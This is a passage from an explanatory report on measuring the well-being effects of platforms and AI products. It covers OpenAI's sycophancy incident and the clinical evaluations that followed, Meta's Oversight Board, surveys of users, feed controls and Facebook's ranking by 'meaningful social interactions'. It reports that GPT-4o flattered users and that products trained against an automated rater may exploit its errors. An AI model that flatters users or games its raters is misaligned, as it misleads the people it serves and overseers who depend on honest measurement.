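Before release, offline tests, which score a model on prepared material, generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model, in what it informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them said that the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly named sycophancy. None of the release tests measured sycophancy either, although the company had discussed the risk for a while and had researchers working on related problems such as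 emotional reliance.

Managers therefore had to weigh good test results against a few people's unease. They released the update because test users had responded well, a decision OpenAI later described as "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

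OpenAI then promised to change its release process. Behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a release, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B test looked good. The company said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

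OpenAI's case alone can't establish that companies should trust their testers over their metrics, particularly since everybody is judging it in hindsight. OpenAI does not say how often testers had felt similar unease about updates that turned out to be fine. If they feel it about every second release, blocking all of those releases would stop many good ones. A company could find out how often testers' concerns prove right by recording them before each launch and comparing them with what happened afterwards.

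The testers' lack of authority is easier to establish. They could examine and judge the model but not stop it, and the numbers that outweighed their judgment did not measure the fault they had half noticed.

### What OpenAI has measured since

In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models, which already covered suicide and self-harm. For each subject, staff write a detailed guide to good and bad responses and have outside experts review it. The company then uses the guide to train and score the model.

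More than 170 clinicians wrote ideal answers, rated responses or gave advice. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared over 1,800 responses from a new version of GPT-5 and earlier models. OpenAI also ran automated tests and estimated how often the model fell short of its guides in real use.

| Subject | Clinicians: fall in undesired answers compared with GPT-4o | Automated tests: compliant answers, August version and October version of GPT-5 | Real use: estimated fall in answers short of the guide |
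|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related problems | 39% | 27%, then 92% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 77%, then 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 50%, then 97% | about 80% |

All three methods point to improvement, but the columns aren't directly comparable. The clinicians used an older model as their baseline, and both their reviews and the automated tests used deliberately difficult conversations. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which publishes the automated scores, warns that the tests are new and may change. Since the same guides shape the training and the scoring, a higher automated score partly shows that the model has learned the guides. The clinicians' ratings are a more independent check, although OpenAI chose the clinicians and some of them helped write the model answers.

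The company also estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. On a service with 500 million weekly users, that would be 750,000 people.

By May 2026, OpenAI was also testing whether ChatGPT could recognize danger that builds gradually. In rare, high-risk cases, a separate model now writes "safety summaries" of earlier conversations for ChatGPT to use later. In long test conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. The announcement doesn't include the rates before and after, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%, which would leave very different numbers of people at risk.

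These tests cover much more than the ones OpenAI used in April 2025, and using earlier context partly addresses the problem with rating single answers. But they still measure whether the chatbot's responses follow a guide, so they can't show whether people who use ChatGPT for a year become lonelier or happier. The 2026 work also concentrates on acute danger, which affects a small minority of users.

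### What Meta's Oversight Board can review

Inside a company, reviewers answer to the managers whose products they judge. Meta set up its Oversight Board partly to avoid this. Meta funds the Board through a trust and appoints the trustees, but under the Board's bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025), nobody may remove a member because of a content decision.

Users of Facebook, Instagram or Threads can ask the Board to review Meta's decision about a post once they have used up their appeals to the company. Meta can also refer cases. The Board chooses which cases to hear, and a panel of five normally aims to decide within 90 days. Meta must then restore or remove the post within seven days unless the law prevents it.

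The Board can also recommend policy changes. Meta must respond publicly within 60 days but doesn't have to agree. Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by December 2025, according to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). In some responses, it has declined to take any action.

The Oversight Board's bylaws list individual posts, photos, videos and comments as things users can appeal, but not ranking. In 2021 a Facebook spokesperson said content-ranking algorithms were outside the scope of appeals. The same year, while reviewing Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump, the Board asked whether the platform's design had amplified his posts. Facebook declined to answer. The Board said the refusal made it difficult to judge whether milder measures taken earlier might have been enough.

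*The Oversight Board’s Dormant Power to Review Facebook’s Algorithms*, a legal essay, argues that the Board already has more authority than Facebook admitted. Its charter entitles it to information "reasonably required" for a decision, and the bylaws let it ask about a post's engagement and reach, which depend heavily on ranking. On this reading, the Board could examine the algorithms in a case and recommend changes to them. In practice, this power is limited because the bylaws allow Meta to decline a request if Meta itself determines that the information isn't reasonably required.

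In an opinion on COVID-19 misinformation, the Oversight Board recommended that Meta commission a study of how its feed and recommendation algorithms amplify harmful health claims, and that it publish its earlier research on the subject. Meta replied in June 2023, in *Oversight Board Selects a PAO on the Removal of COVID-19 Misinformation*, that it would assess whether such a study was feasible.

The Board has since begun reviewing penalties against whole accounts. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board wants to expand its powers in 2026* (2025) reported plans for a pilot, and the Board published its first ruling on a disabled account in June 2026, according to MLex's *Meta’s account bans raise human-rights concerns, its Oversight Board says* (2026). In *What We’re Working on Next*, Board co-chair Carozza (2026) writes that the Board will also examine AI tools that "detect, rank and enforce at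 scale" and pay more attention to teenagers' well-being. He does not announce any power to order a change in ranking.

Even with that power, the Board would need a different standard to judge whether a feed serves users' well-being. It currently judges posts by Meta's content policies and values, with particular concern for free expression, and a feed that follows all of those policies can still keep people awake late into the night.

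### Language models as raters

A company can also have a language model score items using its rating guidelines. OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026) collects June 2026 press reports about Meta's use of language models to review content. According to one, AI is replacing half of human reviews. A model can score far more items than a team of people. It can also read a whole conversation, or descriptions of everything in one person's feed for a week, to look for repetition that raters of single items miss. Researchers have used similar models to re-rank feeds in experiments.

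But a single model may repeat the same mistake across millions of items, and its errors may affect some groups more than others. Meta's systems for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic-language posts 77% of the time, according to leaked documents cited in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026) by the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation. Kennedy and colleagues cite a review that found Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, so it detected possible violations in Arabic at a much higher rate. Newer models may do better than these older systems, but a company has to check this separately for each language and subject.

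To do so, it can have people rate a random sample of items without seeing the model's scores. The sample must include items the model passed, or nobody will discover what it misses. Suppose this check shows that the model catches 80% of hostile posts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If it flags 3% of a feed, the company can estimate the true share of hostile posts:

(0.03 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01) ≈ 0.025, or 2.5%

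If the model wrongly flags 3% of harmless posts in another language, a 3% flag rate in that language could come from a feed with no hostile posts.

A model's flags are less reliable when the problem is rare. If a model that catches 80% of cases and wrongly flags 1% of other users is used to detect a condition affecting 0.15% of users, only about one flag in nine will be correct. OpenAI similarly warns that even small differences in how it measures mental health emergencies can greatly change the numbers it reports.

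Human ratings are also an imperfect standard. When clinicians agree with each other only about three-quarters of the time, no automated rater can agree with all of them. A fairer test is whether the automated rater agrees with a clinician about as often as another clinician would. If a company trains a product to score well with the automated rater, the product may learn to exploit the rater's errors, so the company also needs human raters whose scores are not used in training.

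A model that reads a week of someone's feed may detect that it includes forty dieting videos, but, like a human rater, it can only guess whether that person found them useful or has started skipping meals.

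## Asking users: experience surveys and feed controls

An activity log may record that someone watched a video of a street fight to the end, but not whether they enjoyed it or felt sick afterwards. The simplest way to find out is to ask, which platforms and outside researchers do with surveys. Platforms also put controls in the feed, such as "Not interested" buttons, so that users can give an opinion whenever they like.

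### How surveys go wrong

The people who answer a survey may differ from those who ignore it. Suppose 20% of users had a bad experience last week and are twice as likely to respond as everyone else. The survey would then show a rate of 33%. Inviting more people would not help, because the larger sample would have the same imbalance. Surveys can also underestimate the rate, because anyone who quit the platform after a bad experience never receives one.

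Memory causes other errors. People forget most of what they scrolled past a few days earlier, and they sometimes remember a striking event from last month as having happened in the past week.

Survey results also depend on wording. Verasight's *How often people see unwanted or harmful content while scrolling* (2026), a poll of 1,000 American adults, found that 52% come across "unwanted or emotionally harmful material" on short-video platforms at least sometimes. Respondents could have taken that phrase to mean anything from an annoying prank to a suicide, and "sometimes" to mean every day or twice a year.

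Answers also depend on how much of a person's experience the question covers. Someone might rate each of a hundred recipe videos as worth seeing, regret the three hours they took, and be as satisfied with life as before. Ratings of single posts are closest to what a ranking system controls, but they miss effects that build up. A question about the past week can capture some of those. Life satisfaction reflects long-term effects, but also health, work and family, so the feed's contribution is hard to detect.

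### What Twitter users said about their feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, asked 806 Americans who used Twitter at least a few times a week to rate individual tweets. Each participant installed a browser extension that collected and hid the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all of these tweets in random order.

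Earlier studies had found that emotional posts get more engagement, but people might see angry posts simply because they follow angry accounts. This study compared two feeds for the same person, based on the same followed accounts, so those accounts alone can't explain the differences between the feeds. The differences include the effects of both ranking and adding posts by strangers.

The table shows how the engagement-based feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores vary. A political out-group is the side a person opposes.

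| Rating | Difference (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers, all tweets | +0.12 |
| Hostility expressed towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings towards their own out-group | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
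| Wanting to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed. Participants said they slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. The study therefore supports critics of engagement ranking on political content, but it doesn't show that people would generally be happier with a chronological feed.

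The study also does not show a lasting effect, because participants said how they felt about their opponents immediately after reading each tweet. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that measured affective polarization in general, up to three months after a change in ranking, and found no significant effect. The participants in the Twitter study were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users as a whole, and answering questions about some twenty tweets may have tired them. The findings about the tweets' content are firmer, because using GPT-4, a language model, to judge the same tweets gave broadly similar results.

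The researchers then simulated a feed based on what people said they wanted. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's. But nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, while posts by the other side became rarer, so the feed was more one-sided.

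This result comes from re-ordering about twenty tweets per person, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. With millions of posts to choose from, a platform might find civil posts from the other side that people would welcome. In the simulation, breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards an out-group sharply reduced hostile content without making the feed more one-sided. Platforms that use survey answers in their rankings may face the same choice between giving people what they ask for and improving relations between groups.

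### Instagram's survey of bad experiences

In the summer of 2021, Instagram surveyed users about their experiences over a week. It called the survey the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework, or BEEF. Slides by Instagram (2024), which became public as a court exhibit, list questions about 22 problems. One question was "Have you ever received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram?" People could answer yes, during the last seven days; yes, but longer ago; or no.

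Each person received five of the 22 questions at random. If they reported a problem, follow-up questions covered matters such as where on Instagram it had happened, how often, and what they had done about it. Almost 240,000 users took part, according to CCDH's *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, a summary by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns for tighter regulation of platforms. It gives these rates:

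| Experience in the past seven days | Share of users |
|---|---|
| Saw false or misleading content | 30.3% |
| Saw discrimination against other people | 25.3% |
| Felt worse about themselves because of others' posts | 19.2% |
| Received unwanted sexual advances | 11.9% |
| Saw someone harm themselves or threaten to | 6.7% |

Overall, 51.6% of respondents reported at least one problem in the past week. The 22 problems included app crashes, too many advertisements and too few people seeing one's posts, which are annoyances that most people would not call harm. However, each person answered only five of the questions, so the share who had at least one of the 22 problems must have been higher.

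Among users aged 13 to 15, 27.4% of girls and 14.6% of boys had felt worse about themselves because of others' posts. In the same age group, 14.4% of boys and 8.6% of girls reported being bullied. The breakdown by age covers only the 67.5% of respondents who reached the age question, which Instagram put at the end of the survey.

Estimates from the survey also changed during the analysis. Arturo Bejar, a former Facebook safety executive who returned to work with Instagram's well-being team, told a US Senate subcommittee that the initial figure for unwanted sexual advances among 13- to 15-year-olds was 24.4%, and that Instagram's researchers later revised it to 13% (Bejar, 2023, *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*). He considered the lower figure shocking too, but such a large revision is a good reason to ask how a company processed its answers before relying on any single percentage.

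The averages for how often people had an experience understate the heaviest exposure because Instagram counted every answer of "10+" as ten. A teenager who had seen self-harm forty times in a week counted the same as one who had seen it ten times.

### The Neely Social Media Index

Instagram's survey covered only Instagram, and the company did not intend to publish the results. The University of Southern California's Neely Center runs a public survey that covers many services. The center's *Social Media Index* (2023) reports a nationally representative sample of 1,965 people. The researchers question a panel of American adults repeatedly so they can track changes over time.

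For each service a person uses, the survey asks whether in the past 28 days they:

- witnessed or experienced something that affected them negatively;
- saw content they would consider bad for the world;
- experienced a meaningful connection with others;
- learned something useful or important.

Motyl's *Social Media Experiences Across Nearly 2 Years* reports that by January 2025, X had the highest share of users who had seen content they considered bad for the world, at 33%, followed by Facebook at 25%. On YouTube, 50.9% of users had learned something useful or important. Most users of WhatsApp, FaceTime and text messaging had felt a meaningful connection, and all three had higher rates than any of the big social feeds.

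The index is more useful for judging well-being than a list of problems because it also covers benefits. A platform could reduce bad experiences by making its feed so dull that people stopped caring about it, but users' answers about learning and connection would probably reveal the loss. Researchers have since used the Neely questions to compare experimental feeds.

The rates are not comparable with Instagram's, because they cover four weeks instead of one and leave out teenagers. Small differences between services may also be due to chance. Between March 2023 and January 2025, the share of Nextdoor users who reported learning something useful rose by 7.9%, but the margin of error was 8.1%.

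Trends can also mislead because the users change. Suppose 40 of a platform's 100 users have bad experiences and 20 of those 40 leave. The share of users with bad experiences falls from 40% to 25%, although the feed has not changed. This matters in practice because X lost more than a quarter of its American adult users over the period Motyl studied.

### Why surveys find harm that violation counts miss

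Meta's usual public measure of harmful content is prevalence, the share of all views that go to posts that break its rules. In 2021 a senior executive put the prevalence of hate speech on Facebook at 0.05%. At first, this seems inconsistent with a survey in which a quarter of Instagram users reported seeing discrimination within a week.

The platforms and definitions differ, but much of the gap could be simple arithmetic. If someone views 100 posts a day and 0.05% of views at random are hate speech, the chance of seeing at least one such post in a week is:

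1 − (1 − 0.0005)⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.30, or 30%

Prevalence counts views, whereas the survey counts people. A tiny share of views can therefore affect a large share of users.

Many bad experiences also involve no rule violation. When Bejar led Facebook's safety work, before 2015, well over 90% of the problems people reported did not technically violate company policy. Half of the experiences teenagers described as most intense involved content that looked harmless to staff. A party photo, for example, can upset the only person in the class who wasn't invited.

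People seldom complain, so counting complaints would not fill this gap. In 2021 Bejar wrote to Meta's executives that 51% of Instagram users had a negative experience each week, 1% of those users reported the content, and 2% of those reports got it removed. Out of 10,000 users, 5,100 would have a bad experience, 51 would report it, and about one would get the content removed. If the 51% comes from the BEEF survey, it includes some crashes and excessive advertising, which nobody would report as offensive content, but the number of reports is still very small.

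Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" in a 2025 deposition (Claims Journal, 2026). A Meta spokesperson also pointed out, according to Shepparton News, that a figure on teenagers seeing explicit images came from users' answers, not from a review of posts.

How much this objection matters depends on the question. If a girl says that Instagram made her feel worse about herself, no review of posts could be better evidence of how she feels, though she may be mistaken about the cause. Users' answers are less reliable on false content, because people may call a true story false if they dislike it, and they can't report the falsehoods they believe. The 30.3% in Instagram's survey could therefore be too high or too low. To check, researchers could ask a sample of respondents for permission to have raters assess the posts they saw.

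### Why the surveys do not show that ranking caused the harm

Some of what people report has little to do with ranking. In the BEEF survey, 68.6% of people who had received unwanted sexual advances said it had happened in private messages. Recommendations might still contribute, for example by suggesting a teenager's account to strangers, but changing the order of posts in a feed would not stop the messages. Feeling worse about oneself is more closely connected to the feed. CCDH notes that 40.9% of the people who reported it had felt that way in Feed or Stories, and 36.3% in Search or Explore.

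Even those answers don't show what would have happened with a different ranking. A person who follows fitness models would see plenty of them in a chronological feed too. Comparing platforms has a similar weakness. X may have more users who see harmful content because of its algorithm or moderation, or because people go there to argue about politics.

Surveys can help establish causes when a platform combines them with a randomized comparison. Instagram sent part of the BEEF survey to a holdout group of users who had not received the changes its well-being teams made in the first half of 2021. Users who had received the changes were less likely than the holdout group to report seeing violent images that bothered them or having trouble posting, but more likely to worry about how Instagram used their data. The survey needed so many respondents partly because Instagram wanted to detect differences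 of one percentage point. Because the comparison tested all the changes together, it can't isolate the effect of ranking.

### Do the buttons work?

Pressing "Not interested" is like answering a one-question survey, except that users expect their answer to change what they see. If it doesn't, the button may be worse than no button, because it gives people a false sense of control.

*Does this button work?*, a study by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's feed-control buttons. It ran from December 2021 to June 2022, according to Thoughtworks, a consultancy that worked on the study. Through a browser extension, 22,722 volunteers shared data covering about 568 million videos. The researchers combined a randomized experiment with a machine-learning model. Randomization was important because people often lose interest in a subject anyway, so a topic may fade from the feed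 whether or not they press a button.

The team counted a recommendation as unwanted if it resembled a video the volunteer had rejected. To judge this, they rated the similarity of 40,000 pairs of videos, according to Popular Science's *Clicking ‘dislike’ on YouTube probably doesn’t do much to customize your feed*. If someone rejected an anti-vaccine video, for example, the button had worked if they then received a cat video but failed if they received another anti-vaccine video.

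Engadget reported the share of unwanted recommendations that each control prevented:

| Control | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

In the accompanying survey, 39.3% of participants said they had seen no change in their recommendations after using the controls, according to TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want*. Some watched videos while logged out to protect their recommendations.

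The volunteers had chosen to install a tool called RegretsReporter, so they were probably less happy with YouTube than most people. YouTube may also have improved its controls since 2022. Mozilla's test was rather strict, because someone who presses "Not interested" may be rejecting one video and not everything like it. But this ambiguity is a fault in the control, since neither the user nor YouTube can be sure what the button means.

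### Telling Facebook in words

On 13 October 2026, Meta introduced a Facebook control that largely removes this ambiguity by letting users describe in their own words what they want to see more or less of. Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, reports that the feature covers the main feed and short videos, and that Meta says recommendations respond immediately. After someone presses "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may also ask what they liked or disliked. Users can edit the list of interests it has inferred from their activity.

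A written request still has to compete with predictions based on behaviour. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, describe one way to combine them, which adds a term to the usual weighted sum:

new score = S + w × v

Here S is the ordinary score, v predicts how well the item fits the user's request, and w is the request's weight. A language model judges in advance how well many sample items fit sample requests, and a faster model learns to imitate those judgments so that the system can respond at once. The system can also use the request during retrieval, which matters because re-ranking can only reorder posts that have already been retrieved.

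Suppose a user asks for more local news and fewer disaster videos. A disaster video has an ordinary score of 0.30 and a fit of 0.1, while a local news story has a score of 0.20 and a fit of 0.9. If the weight on fit, w, is 0.1, the disaster video still ranks higher, by 0.31 to 0.29. If w is 0.2, the news story ranks higher, by 0.38 to 0.32. The request therefore moves the news story above the video only if the company sets w high enough.

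Platforms typically set such weights through A/B tests, as Carroll and colleagues note. A company that judges those tests by viewing time may choose a low weight because the control works and people watch less. In Carroll and colleagues' study, 19 users of the film site Letterboxd felt more in control and more satisfied with this method, but such a small study of choosing films is weak evidence about a social feed.

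### When instructions and behaviour conflict

A user might ask for fewer disaster videos on Monday, then watch one to the end on Thursday. They may have changed their mind, or they may have given in to an impulse they were trying to control. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, the request came from system 2, but the viewing may have come from system 1. If the platform treats the viewing as newer and better evidence of what the user wants, the control fails in the situation the user wanted it for.

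According to Trattner (2026) in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, Meta combines users' written instructions with its existing signals. The company's published descriptions suggest that some of these instructions are temporary. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* that an interest a user adds on Facebook gets extra weight only for a limited period. On Threads, Meta's text-based network, requests that users address to the algorithm in public posts last three days, according to PPC Land.

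Letting a request expire makes sense for someone who wants extra football during a tournament, but much less for someone recovering from an eating disorder who asks never to see dieting videos. Trattner, who studies news recommenders, argues that platforms should distinguish between showing less of a topic, pausing it for a month and excluding it until further notice. A pause or exclusion should then last for its stated term, whatever the user watches, unless they deliberately change it. "Show less" requests could still adapt to behaviour.

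This would make some mistakes last longer. Systems classify posts imperfectly, and a person who excludes "dieting" might lose useful advice about diabetes. Trattner therefore wants platforms to show users how they have interpreted a request and let them correct the interpretation. Researchers could test whether platforms keep these promises by checking whether an excluded topic returns early. He points out that a control that passes such a test might not improve anyone's mental health.

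### When few people use the controls

The most effective button in Mozilla's study reduced unwanted recommendations by 43%. Suppose 2% of users press it, in line with the Partnership on AI workshop's estimate of how few ever adjust their settings. If those users would otherwise receive as many unwanted recommendations as anyone else, the platform's total falls by less than 1% (2% × 43%).

Such low use may lead a company to overestimate how many people are content. Some surely are, but others may not know that the controls exist, or may have tried them and given up when nothing changed. A survey of people who don't use the controls could distinguish these groups, which viewing records can't.

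Better design might also help. At Facebook, Bejar's team worked with teenagers to rewrite its reporting tools in words that matched their experiences. The share of 13- and 14-year-olds who completed the process rose from 11% to 82%, even though the later version had more steps. Those teenagers had already started to report a problem, so the figures don't show how many people would open a settings page unprompted. Plain-language controls make it easier for users to say what they want, but those who don't notice a problem, don't believe that asking will help or forget to ask will still get the default feed.

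## Well-being measures used as ranking targets at Facebook and YouTube

Facebook and YouTube have both tried to use users' survey answers to improve their ranking targets. In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would rank posts by "meaningful social interactions", which it expected to be good for people's well-being. By then, YouTube had spent about three years adding survey answers to a system built to increase viewing time. Facebook's attempt is better documented because lawyers for Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave internal documents to Congress, and journalists reported on them in 2021.

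### The research on active and passive use

Facebook justified the change with research that separates active from passive use of social media. Active use means exchanging messages or comments with other people, and passive use means scrolling and watching without taking part. Ginsberg and Burke (2017), both Facebook employees, summarized this research for the company in *Hard Questions*. In one experiment, students told to read Facebook for ten minutes were in a worse mood at the end of the day than students told to post or talk to friends there. In a study that Facebook ran with Carnegie Mellon University, people who exchanged more messages and comments reported improvements in loneliness, depression and social support. The improvements were larger when people talked with close friends, and posting status updates alone was not enough to produce them.

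This is rather weak support for re-ranking the feeds of two billion people. Ten minutes of compulsory reading is a poor model of years of ordinary use, and people may write to their friends more because they are starting to feel better. Even if talking to friends helps people, conversations prompted by a feed may help less than ones they would have started anyway. One study in the summary also fits the theory poorly. It found that people who liked twice as many posts as average reported worse mental health, even though liking a post is an action and Facebook's new measure gave points for it.

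The company also had a commercial reason for the change. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, cite internal memos showing that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and that staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook. The two aims can be compatible because, as an employee said in a training video, "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them." But a rise in comments would show only that the commercial aim had succeeded.

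### From a survey panel to a points system

For years, Facebook had asked a panel of several thousand people which content they found most meaningful. On a call with investors on 31 January 2018, Zuckerberg said the company would now measure the interactions that people reported as meaningful, including those away from Facebook. He gave the example of someone who sees a post and later talks about it with a person who matters to them (Facebook's transcript, *Meta Platforms, Inc. (FB) 2017 Q4 法說會逐字稿*).

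A panel of thousands of people can't score every post for every user, so Facebook needed recorded actions to stand in for meaningful conversations, and a model to predict those actions. Mosseri (2018), who ran Facebook's News Feed at the time, explained in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the feed would favour posts that people were likely to discuss with their friends.

According to Metz in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, staff had little more than a month to decide how much each action should count. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about who responded than about the kind of response. Many put little value on having a post reshared, because they saw that as an exchange between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

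The team also used experiments that gave some posts slightly more likes or comments. From the results, it predicted how many more posts people would write after getting such feedback. An action could therefore get a high weight because it kept people posting, whether or not it made them happier.

Metz gives these weights for the first half of 2018:

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without text | 5 |
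| Response to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

The two accounts agree, except that Hagey and Horwitz give 30 points for some responses to invitations. Text counted as significant if it had at least five different words or similar units. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

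A family photo with 40 likes and two significant comments, all from friends whose responses count in full, would earn 40 + 60 = 100 points. A news story about immigration that starts an argument among strangers, drawing ten "angry" reactions and twelve significant comments, would earn (50 + 360) × 0.3 = 123 points. The news story scores higher even though strangers' responses count for only 30 percent as much as friends' responses.

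By this stage, the measure reflected little of the research. The studies found benefits in talking with close friends, and the panel asked people which interactions they found meaningful. The points system counted actions and ignored what people wrote, so a five-word insult earned as many points as five words of sympathy. Jenna Burrell of Data & Society, a research institute, noted that Facebook's document on the weights didn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

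### Less time on Facebook

Facebook (2018) reported that its changes had cut the time people spent on the platform by roughly 50 million hours a day, about 5% of the total, or two minutes for each of its 1.4 billion daily users. Stray treats the fall as a result of adding meaningful social interactions to the video product. But the fall happened in the last quarter of 2017, before the points system was in use, when Facebook was showing fewer viral videos. Zuckerberg attributed it to new video recommendations and other quality changes.

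The fall in time spent is still evidence that Facebook would accept less use, though the lost time earned the company less than average. On the same call, the finance chief said that Facebook made less money per hour from passive video. Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, added that people who look at more posts give the company more chances to make money.

The effect of the 2018 ranking change on time spent is less clear. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on Facebook fell, while Metz cites an internal note saying that people spent more time looking at their News Feeds. Both could be true if people used other parts of Facebook less. The change also slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of daily users. In India, however, it reduced daily use on Android phones, and by September 2018 Facebook was mixing in more video in 11 countries. Those decisions show that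 managers judged a measure of meaningful interaction largely by how much people used the product.

### Anger and reshares

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to a Facebook official that his company's most divisive posts were spreading furthest. One, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while articles on self-care and animals struggled. His staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

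BuzzFeed had lost traffic after the change, so it had a reason to blame the algorithm. But a Facebook analysis that November found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that other popular publishers had the same problem. Controversial subjects may attract both clicks and hostile comments, so this doesn't prove that the comments caused the clicks. Facebook's researchers also wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares", which the new system rewarded with up to 30 points each.

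Political parties adapted as well. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new algorithm. Parties in Spain told Facebook that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. These parties had an interest in blaming Facebook for their own negativity, and nobody compared them with similar parties that the change had not affected. Still, their accounts fit Goodhart's law, since the parties had learned what the measure counted and were posting more of it.

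The emoji reactions caused a separate dispute. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merril and Oremus, 2021) reports that from 2017 Facebook's ranking counted each reaction, including "angry", as five likes. The magazine Reason objected that people pressed "love" about 11 billion times a week and "angry" only 429 million times. By that count, "love" contributed about 25 times as many points, so the extra weight can't have mainly favoured anger, although each "angry" still raised a post's score as much as each "love".

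### Which fixes Facebook adopted

Facebook's "integrity" team, which was responsible for the quality and trustworthiness of posts, warned about the amplification of anger, and managers had a mixed record of responding, according to Nieman Lab (2021). One target was "downstream MSI", an extra boost for posts that people were likely to share or comment on further down a chain of reshares.

| Proposed change | Outcome |
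|---|---|
| Reduce the downstream boost for political and health posts | Adopted in spring 2020, after tests showed less false content |
| Extend this to other posts | Zuckerberg declined to do so broadly in April 2020 |
| Give "angry" less weight | Cut to 1.5 points, then to zero in a change planned for October 2020 |
| Put less weight on predicted comments and shares for political posts | Facebook announced in August 2021 that it was expanding tests |

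Anna Stepanov, who led the work on these proposals, recorded why Zuckerberg wouldn't extend the first change. He was open to testing it, she wrote, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook had introduced MSI, short for meaningful social interactions, as a substitute for well-being. Now a fall in MSI was a reason to reject a change that staff expected to reduce false and divisive posts. The change would also have affected many harmless reshares, and the points system couldn't show whether the loss to people who enjoy them outweighed the benefit.

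Facebook replied that the critics blamed too much on ranking. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said people will find ways to exploit any optimization and that the integrity team existed to deal with this. Another spokesperson told Metz that the 2018 change was no "sea change", because the ranking already used likes, comments and shares. The spokesperson also said the company had tested the change at three strengths before launch.

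### Whether people's well-being improved

In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to find out whether the change had made users better off, according to a leaked document cited in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024). The survey compared users who had received the new ranking with a holdout group that had gone six months without it, and found no difference in general well-being. If the groups were of equal size, such a survey would measure the difference to within about 0.012 standard deviations, so it would very likely have detected a substantial average benefit.

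A separate comparison found a 0.5% increase in the number of people who gave the highest satisfaction rating. Other Facebook surveys that summer found that many users thought their feeds had got worse.

The well-being result is stronger evidence against Facebook's original hope than it is evidence that the company caused no harm. Both groups used a platform where publishers and political parties were writing posts to suit the new algorithm. If angrier posts made everyone a little less happy, the two groups could still have given the same answers. An average can also stay the same when some people gain and others lose.

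Users had heard that their feeds were changing for their own good, but Facebook did not publish the finding, which was the best evidence that the change had not measurably benefited them. Two years after the survey, Stray could find no public evaluation of the change and could only presume that meaningful social interactions had increased.

### YouTube's billion hours

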